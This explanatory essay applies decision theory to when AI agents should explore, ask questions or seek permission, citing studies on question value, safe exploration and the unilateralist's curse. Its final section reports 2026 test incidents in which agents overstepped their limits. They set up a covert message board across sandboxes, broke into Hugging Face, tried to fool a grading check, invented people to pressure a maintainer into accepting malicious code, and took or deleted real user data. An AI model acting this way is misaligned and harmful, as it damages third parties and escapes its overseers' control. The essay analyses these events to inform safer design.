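In Calibrate-Then-Act, the language model compares the options itself, whereas Dong and colleagues use a formula. Their agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and suggests several questions. It then predicts how each possible answer would change the probabilities. A question's net value is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now, minus the cost of asking. This is the same formula as the one for the value of a computation. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

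This makes the agent more thorough when more is at stake. In one test, it earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. If each question deducts 0.05 points, a question has to raise the chance of naming the right animal by 5 percentage points, but the chance of a right diagnosis by only 0.5 percentage points. Another agent asked questions until it was 90% confident. In one diagnosis, that agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome, while the agent using the formula continued to 13 and changed its answer to constipation. In an animal game, the agent using the formula stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence. The other agent took 17 questions to reach the same answer.

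Dong and colleagues compared the formula with simpler policies at five prices, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each score is for ten animal games and one diagnosis, after subtracting the cost of questions:

| Cost per question | Best simpler policy | Its score | Score with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
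| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The simpler policies had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and reported the best one at each question cost. But if the agent's probabilities are right, the formula should never do worse on average than asking nothing, because the agent asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that Gemini overestimated the value of its questions. The optimizer's curse could explain some of this, since the agent picks the question with the highest estimated value from several candidates.

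The formula also reduced the number of questions GPT-4.1 asked when it had to predict which flight a user would prefer. With 0.01 deducted from the reward for each question, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 1.5 questions using the formula and earned the same reward, before deductions, as a policy that always asked four.

### Better questions may not be enough

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested a related method on a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A "captain" has up to 40 shots to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid, and can ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A program keeps a sample of the boards that fit what the captain has learned so far. The language model suggests questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the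 board. If the true answer is "yes" with probability *p*, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, the gain is

*H*(*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*) − *H*(*ε*), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

With a 10% error rate, a question with even odds of a "yes" provides 0.53 bits of information, while one with a 10% chance of a "yes" provides 0.21.

The program then asks a question if 0.95 times the chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the chance of a hit now. Otherwise it shoots. For example, if the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting, a question must raise that chance above 42.1%.

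Improving the questions alone raised the accuracy scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it cut the share of Llama-4-Scout's questions that could reveal nothing new from 18.5% to 0.2%. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat an unaided GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. So the weaker models mainly struggled to use the answers, and this weakness would also limit any method that only helps an agent decide when to explore.

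The researchers could easily write a program that generates possible Battleship boards, but a coding agent has no such program for everything that might be true of an old database. The researchers also got similar improvements on *Guess Who?*, another game with a fixed set of possibilities, where better questions and guesses raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90%.

### Training agents to explore selectively

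Hua and colleagues instead train the model to judge when exploration is worthwhile. Their agent keeps notes on what it has seen, and a separate reward model learns which notes tend to lead to success from a given situation. The reward for exploration is the larger of two numbers:

- the score of the agent's current notes
- *γ*² times the score of those notes with the newly discovered information added

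The discount *γ* is squared because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it finds. With *γ* at 0.9, looking is better than acting on the old notes only if the new information raises the score by more than 23%.

The researchers first teach the agent to undo its actions, such as by pressing a "back" button. Otherwise, visiting a wrong screen could seem like a mistake even when it was useful, because the agent never returned. They also compare actions only with others taken in the same situation after the same number of visits. Without this restriction, the agent explored more at first, but then its exploration and success rate both collapsed.

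The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, completed 82% of tasks on a simulated Android phone, compared with 50% before training and 62% with the best alternative training method. On desktop computer tasks, the figures were 64%, 34% and 56%. By contrast, general encouragement to explore lowered the success rates of agents trained in other ways in 8 of 12 comparisons.

These success rates leave out the time and money spent on extra steps, which only *γ* takes into account. On the phone tasks, agents took an average of 13 steps with *γ* at 0.5, 23 at 0.9 and 45 at 1. The researchers chose 0.9 for every environment. A user who pays more for each step, or is in more of a hurry, would have to retrain the model to change this balance. The training also relies on actions that the agent can undo, so it is little help in deciding how an agent should treat an irreversible one.

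### When the cost is unstated or ignored

In each of these methods, the researchers set the cost of exploring rather than having the agent estimate it. Ding and colleagues state it in the instructions, Dong and colleagues put it into their formula, and the other two teams chose a discount in advance. A developer who asks an agent to fix a crash will rarely assign a numerical cost to an hour of delay.

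The agent may not need to know exactly how much a trial costs. If a perfect trial is worth 12 points, for example, the agent would choose to run it whether it estimated the cost at 2 points or 8.

In a single decision, an agent can lose more by overestimating a trial's cost or underestimating its gain than by making the opposite error. If a trial actually costs 4 points, an agent that thinks it costs 16 can lose almost 12 points by skipping it, while one that thinks it costs 1 can lose at most 3 by running it.

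A model that is told the penalty for a wrong answer may not take it into account. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied this penalty and found that models barely changed how often they declined to answer, even though their stated confidence was often informative. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold falls to 50%, so the model should decline less often.

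Similarly, in the question-answering task without explicit probabilities, Qwen sometimes mentioned the cost of searching in its reasoning but often decided by whether a plausible answer came to mind. A formula outside the model avoids this problem because it always includes the cost.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Ding and colleagues deliberately corrupted the probabilities in the file-reading task to see how much the trained agent relied on them.

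| Probabilities given to the agent | Likeliest option correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the filename model | 67% | 0.269 |
| The same, with 40% of predictions scrambled | 52% | 0.251 |
| Equal for every option | 46% | 0.251 |
| Reversed, with 95% confidence in the wrong option | 33% | 0.203 |

The researchers conclude that the method tolerates moderate errors, and the reward does fall gradually. But the agent they trained without any probabilities earned a reward of 0.259, so on average the scrambled and equal probabilities were slightly worse than none.

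Confident errors did the most damage, as they do in the coding example. If the rewrite has a 30% chance of working, an agent that has no idea and estimates 50% will build the trial and lose nothing. An agent that estimates 5% will install the lock and lose 8 points on average. The overconfident agent described earlier, which estimated 95%, loses 24.

A model's own confidence can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer factual questions, then gave them a chance to decline. Their confidence better predicted whether they would stand by an answer than whether it was right. GPT-4o declined to give 85% of its wrong answers, but also 65% of its right ones. Gemma 4 31B declined to give 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, so its decision to decline was a very weak sign of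 whether it was right.

### Why calibration can leave decisions unchanged

Even a well-calibrated probability may be the wrong one for the decision. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based world. At each decision point, a monitoring program could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail even though an expert could still rescue only one. The program should hand over that one and quit the other, but the common approach of handing over whenever the estimated chance of failure is high treats them the same.

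The researchers replayed each task to the same point and tried every option to see what each would have achieved. When the estimated chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged.

The reason is that this kind of recalibration changes the numbers without changing their order. If the program hands over every task that scores above a cut-off, it can hand over the same tasks after recalibration by moving the cut-off. Calibration matters more when a calculation fixes the cut-off. For example, if the coding agent gives a 40% chance to rewrites that work only 5% of the time, correcting the estimate would stop it from building trials that aren't worth 4 points.

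Training the monitoring program to predict the payoff from handing over, instead of the chance of failure, cut its regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Both versions used the same information about each task and the same type of model. This training requires tasks that can be rerun from the same point, but a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the improvement.

Those tests used an expert with access to the solution. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. A program trained on the results of handing over asked for help in 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for one that relied on the chance of failure, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was having the same model check its work and answer again.

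## When should possible harm rule out an exploratory step?

Possible harm should rule out an exploratory step when the expected damage and the step's other downsides together outweigh the value of the information. The agent's operators can also rule out a step in advance, even if the agent calculates that it is worthwhile.

Up to now the coding agent has built its trial on a private copy of the database. Suppose it can only run the trial on the live database, with a 0.001 chance of corrupting customer records, a loss of 10,000 points. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 points, which raises the total deducted for the trial from 4 points to 14. The lower threshold then rises from 4/40, or 0.10, to 14/40, or 0.35, and the upper threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

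In general, if *q* is the chance of damage and *D* is its size, the thresholds are

lower: (*c* + *qD*)/*g*

upper: 1 − (*c* + *qD*)/*l*.

| Chance of damage worth 10,000 | Expected damage | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.0016 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.002 | 20 | never worth running | never worth running |

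### Errors about rare damage

If the true chance of damage is 0.001 but the agent estimates it at 0.0001, it will use a threshold of 0.125. For a rewrite with a 20% chance of working, the agent will calculate an expected gain of 3 points (0.2 × 40 − 5), but the trial actually loses 6 points on average (0.2 × 40 − 14 = −6).

Overestimating the downside of a harmless trial is usually a worse mistake than underestimating it, but the reverse is true when the trial has a small chance of causing damage. An agent that overestimates the risk and skips the trial misses at most 16 points, while the loss from underestimating the risk has no such limit. If the true chance of damage were 0.01, the same trial would lose 96 points on average.

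Experience is a poor guide to such small probabilities. An agent that has run 100 trials without an accident has learned very little about the risk, because it would have a 90% chance of the same result if the risk were 0.001 per trial and a 99% chance if it were 0.0001. The agent would need about 3,000 trials without an accident to make a risk of 0.001 implausible, and if the risk were 0.001, that many trials would cause three accidents on average.

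If the agent can't tell which figure is right, it should average them, weighting each by its chance of being right. The larger figure will mostly determine the result. If 0.001 has a one-in-three chance of being right and 0.0001 has a two-in-three chance, the average is 0.0004. The threshold is then 20%, so the trial in the example only breaks even.

### Why irreversible steps need a larger margin

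Irreversible damage also removes later choices, and an estimate of the damage can easily leave this out. Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that when a project could cause such damage, uncertainty about its environmental costs can lower its net benefit, and an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project somewhat.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in a simple form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it wild and decide again later. Development is permanent. By the time of the later decision, the planner will know what the land is worth in each condition. Let *W* be the later benefit if the land is still wild and *B* the later benefit if it is built on. The gain from keeping the choice open, called the option value,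 is

E[max(*W*, *B*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*B*]).

This is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility in Good's theorem. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

The coding agent could face the same choice with an old archive that takes up space. Suppose deleting it is worth 2 points today and another 20 from tomorrow on, but there is a 1% chance that somebody needs the archive, which would make having it tomorrow worth 1,000 points. If the agent will learn nothing by tomorrow, it should delete the archive now for 22 points, since deleting it tomorrow yields only 20. If the archive's owner will reply by tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.8 points. The option value is therefore 29.8 − 20 = 9.8 points, and the agent should delete the archive today only if that day's benefit is greater than 9.8 points.

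*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of maize, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that breeders might use to create maize that regrows every year. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected future benefit is $3.11 billion if the land is developed and $0.76 billion if it is preserved. The option value is still $328 million, so development now is justified only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

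According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, waiting has this value only under three conditions: the benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more. Fisher and Hanemann add an assumption that is important for exploration, that the learning doesn't come from the irreversible act itself. Botanists can study the wild maize without clearing the land. But if the coding agent can learn about the database feature only by running the live trial, it learns nothing by waiting and has to find another source of information, such as a private copy or a person who knows the system.

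### Agents that try everything

Bandit methods allow bad choices because the agent can make up for them later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which the agent can't recover from a bad choice. It must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. No method can guarantee a good result here, so every guarantee in this field has to assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get help.

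Judging an agent only by how well it does from wherever it ends up subtly assumes that mistakes are recoverable. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its behaviour eventually approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. An agent that has entered Hell easily meets this standard because nothing it does there makes any difference.

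Even this weak standard is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever.

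The proof starts from the fact that an agent can never rule out by experience a "heaven", where it would receive maximal rewards forever. Suppose it has tried some action a thousand times and then gives it up. In one possible environment, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, but the next attempt would have led to heaven. The agent's guarantee has to cover that environment too, so it can't permanently give up on anything, even a course of action that always has at least a small chance of destroying it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

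The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring once the expected gain from trying an unlikely option no longer exceeds the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always yields a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that this change never comes and a 25% probability that it has already come. With a discount factor of 0.9, one attempt at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the risky action will ever yield a reward is below 1%, and no further attempt is worthwhile. This agent may miss a permanent improvement, but it doesn't have to keep taking the risk. Language-model agents work on finite tasks and have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality, so for them the theorem is mainly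 a reason not to treat complete exploration as an ideal.

### Constraints that depend on prior knowledge

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. A common form is

maximise E[reward] subject to E[harm] ≤ *d*.

If *d* were 2 points per trial, the live trial would be ruled out whatever its chance of success, because its expected damage is 10 points.

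It is hard for an agent to stay within the limit while it is still learning which actions are harmful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two methods that guarantee this. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy it knows to be safe by some margin, that it periodically returns to its starting state, and that it can observe the harm it does. The coding agent may know that the lock is safe, and it can restore a private copy after each attempt. But on the live database it can't undo everything, and corrupted records may go unnoticed for weeks.

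### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent without this knowledge can ask a mentor, which is a person or trusted program, to choose an action for it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

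In a test, Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

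*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness. Its agent starts with the most probable theory of how the world works and adds the next most probable until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those theories. The agent defers to its mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

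They prove that if the share is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The argument uses a theory that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No evidence can refute this theory while the event has never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids the event. If the agent initially gives this theory probability *w* and considers a share *β* of its beliefs, the chance that it respects the precedent is at least

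1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*.

With *w* at 1%, a share of 99.99% gives a guarantee of 99%, while a share of 95% guarantees nothing.

A major advantage of the method is that the designers don't have to describe the disaster in advance. But the proof applies equally to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also leave the first use of an excellent new design to its mentor. The method also needs far too much computation for realistic environments, so it is an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

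### How often does a safe agent have to ask?

Small risks add up over a long task, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the task gets longer, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most regions and has to guess.

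The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It then learns to imitate the mentor, and asks for help when its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. As the task gets longer, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

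The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards in an endless variety of situations, with no resets. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Since the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, the mentor's mistakes weaken the guarantee.

An agent's questions can become ever rarer and still be very frequent. For an agent that describes each situation with *n* numbers, the 2024 upper bound on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Without constant and logarithmic factors, this allows questions on 10% of a million steps when *n* is 1, and on 72% when *n* is 10. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't show that a coding agent will soon be able to work alone.

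Asking for help after causing damage is a weaker protection than asking first. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't escape from, and to request help if they entered one. That works when a person can fix the problem, such as by putting a fallen object back on the table, but not when an agent has deleted records that have no backup.

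### The case for treating permission as a limit

An agent can weigh a lack of permission against the gain from acting, or it can refuse to act without permission however large the gain. If the coding agent's estimates were perfect and it counted everybody's losses, weighing would produce the higher total. With a 50% chance that the rewrite works, the live trial is worth 20 − 4 − 10 = 6 points on average, which the agent would give up by refusing to run it.

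A limit is useful because an agent's risk estimates can be wrong. The agent that mistook a risk of 0.001 for 0.0001 went ahead when it should have stopped. A cap of 2 points on expected harm would not have stopped it, because it would have used the same mistaken figure to calculate an expected harm of 1. A rule against touching the live database without approval doesn't depend on that figure. The optimizer's curse makes the problem worse, because an agent comparing many risky shortcuts tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated.

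The people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit. In the example where the live trial is worth 6 points overall, the developer gains 16 and the customers lose 10. A longer task increases the imbalance. With forty storage problems, a working rewrite gains 1,600 points, so the lower threshold, with the damage included, falls to 14/1,600, or about 0.9%. The customers still face the same risk and have no say in it.

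With many agents, even good individual judgment isn't enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are unbiased. If each acts on its own estimate, the step will happen whenever the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea. If each of *N* agents independently misjudges a harmful step with probability *e*, the chance that at least one takes it is

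1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

For 200 agents that each misjudge with probability 1%, this is 87%.

When several agents could each take the same step, they can reduce the risk that one acts on an overestimate by demanding stronger evidence. Bostrom and colleagues model a case where the step's true value and the error in each agent's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. They calculate that each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. To set its threshold, an agent must know roughly how many others could take the same step, and a language-model agent seldom does.

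Giving the decision to one person is simpler. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, removes the bias towards action. That person doesn't have to be wiser than the agents. If one manager makes a single decision for all 200 agents and also errs 1% of the time, the chance of a mistake falls from 87% to 1%. If 200 managers each approve one agent's request independently, the chance returns to 87%.

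The figure of 87% assumes independent errors, but copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 200 misjudge the step and a 99% chance that none do. This is much safer than independent errors if a single mistake does all the damage. If each mistake does separate damage, the average is two harmful steps in both cases, but with fully shared errors, either all 200 harmful steps happen or none do.

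### The case against a fixed limit

A limit can block valuable discoveries. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed publication. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its reply mainly on this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures in past societies may have discouraged independent action too much.

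The objection has less force for an agent that can explain its idea to someone authorized to approve it. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The coding agent can tell the developer that the rewrite looks promising and that the trial needs live data, so the discovery is lost only if the developer wrongly refuses. Ellsberg had no comparable option, because the officials who could have approved publication were keeping the papers secret.

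Vague permissions are a more practical problem. An instruction to fix a crash leaves unclear whether the agent may read customer records in the error log or restart a server that other teams use. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment. A list of forbidden actions will therefore have gaps, but an agent that may do only what somebody has explicitly allowed will stop constantly over harmless steps.

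Stopping for approval takes up other people's time. If we subtract 1 point for each question the developer has to answer, asking before each of twenty harmless file searches cancels half the gain from a successful rewrite. Adding more approvers can also create the opposite bias to the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them can block a good step. If ten people must agree and each independently rejects 5% of good proposals, together they will block about 40% of them.

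These objections are reasons to avoid limits that are too broad or too vague, but they don't show that the agent should decide for itself when to cross one. The operators can weigh expected benefits against expected damage when they set the limit, knowing how many agents they run and who would be hurt. Within that limit, the agent can use the ordinary thresholds. It would then need approval to try a step on the live database, but not on a private copy.

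### When asking first beats acting and abstaining

Suppose the rewrite has a 50% chance of working, and a harmless trial has an average net gain of 16 points. The agent doesn't know whether the live database has a backup. If there is a backup, the trial can't do lasting damage and the developer will allow it. If there is no backup, the trial would lose 500 points on average and the developer will refuse. Asking the developer subtracts 1 point.

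| | The developer would allow it | The developer would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Run the trial | 16 | −500 |
| Do not run it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 15 | −1 |

If the agent is 95% sure that the developer would agree, running the trial without asking loses 9.8 points on average, and asking gains 14.2. In general, let *a* be the chance that the developer would agree, *k* the cost of asking, *G* the gain from an acceptable step and *H* the loss from an unacceptable one. Asking is better than both alternatives when

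*k*/*G* < *a* < 1 − *k*/*H*.

The thresholds are calculated as for a perfect trial, with the question in place of the trial. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of permission is between about 6% and 99.8%. An agent that is 99% sure of permission should therefore still ask, because the possible loss is 500 times the loss from asking.

If asking carried no penalty and the answer were reliable, asking would never do worse than acting at once or holding back, because the agent would go ahead if the developer agreed and hold back otherwise. With a penalty of 1 point, asking is better only on average.

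An approver who sometimes makes mistakes is still useful. If the developer wrongly approved 2% of the dangerous trials, the average gain from asking would fall only from 14.2 to 13.7. Asking would be useless if the developer approved everything, because the answer could never change what the agent does.

The approver also has to understand the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that a mentor may never take a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions by accident, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. Their guarantees, and those of Plaut and colleagues, are for cases where the mentor chooses the action. Asking only "May I run this?" gives weaker protection than explaining what could go wrong and asking what the developer would do.

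Waiting for the answer can also cause harm, but the agent can often reduce it with a reversible step that it already has permission to take. If people keep losing work to the crash while the developer is asleep, the agent should install the lock and leave the live trial until morning.

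## What happened when agents explored beyond their permission?

In 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. Many of them had run out of permitted ways to finish a task and kept exploring anyway. The largest effort, at OpenAI, involved hundreds of agents and didn't improve their scores.

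These were unsanctioned actions, which means that they went beyond what the agents' operators had authorised, whether or not anyone had explicitly forbidden them.

### How a note led to a break-in

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but all the agents could install software from the same internal server.

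OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to a training run on 12 May, when an agent lacked a file it needed. The agent considered leaving a note on the shared server in case another agent had the file, judged that this probably wouldn't work, and left the note anyway.

Judged only by the agent's own task, leaving the note was a good decision, because it took almost no effort and an answer would have been valuable. But OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, and the note mattered mainly because other agents could see it. Agents that found such notes began to write their own, and the server became a message board. By the end of May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

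OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the crash didn't know about the board.

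Agents built a new board the next day. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details they had found on the internet to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of parts of its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the following day.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

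Agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Why the attack couldn't raise the scores

The agents already had a way to get full marks before they attacked Hugging Face. Within four hours, they had found out how to work out the flag for any task, which was all an agent needed to submit, according to a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

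The agents had read the public paper about ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent found the flag in the intended way. They expected to fail this check and spent days looking for ways to fool it, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. When METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants in the attack, 97 appeared to be seeking access to the grading program or information about it.

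The agents therefore highly valued information that couldn't improve their results. Finding out that the check didn't exist would have saved them the effort, but an agent couldn't test this by submitting its flag, because submitting ended its run.

Some agents tried to get around this by sending information about the grading back to the others after their own runs had ended. This could disrupt the grading and make the sender fail. One agent, considering a riskier version, estimated that the experiment would help only in the remaining cases, at most 5%, and had perhaps a 20% or greater chance of spoiling its own task, so it called the experiment off. The comparison made sense for the agent's own score, but it left out any harm to OpenAI or anyone else.

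Other agents accepted such risks for the group's benefit. One tried to restart its own sandbox to find out what would happen, and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent still had a very large budget and was reluctant to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to.

In theory, self-interested agents who share information leave experiments that take a lot of resources to others. METR noticed no such free-riding here. The agents shared results widely, which made unlikely paths more attractive to a group that OpenAI had never wanted to exist.

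### The incidents at AISI and Anthropic

AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks and gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm.

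These figures don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which agents in later runs found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs, in its own tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

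| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details in the task led to the real internet | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the real company's user data and deleted a user account |
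| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data |

Anthropic at first described three of these cases as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

### Did the agents leave harm out of the calculation?

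An agent that ignores harm to other people will set its threshold for exploring too low. The agent that weighed 5% against 20% seems to fit this explanation.

METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but that this rarely changed what they did. A few refused to join after noticing the problem. Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

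Anthropic tested whether clearer evidence of possible harm would change Mythos 5's behaviour. It replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, after editing the preceding text to make the target look more clearly real. With the edits, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. The model apparently recognised the possible harm but did not give it enough weight to change its decision.

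Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software there. Even then, in 22% of replays, the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In replays of the original situation, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

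Anthropic also asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, and it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it didn't have permission. So the model treated a lack of permission as a reason to stop, but it rarely checked whether it had permission.

### Did they use the wrong probabilities?

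The agents at OpenAI were wrong about how the test graded them, which made the attack seem much more valuable than it was. Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its actions could affect anyone.

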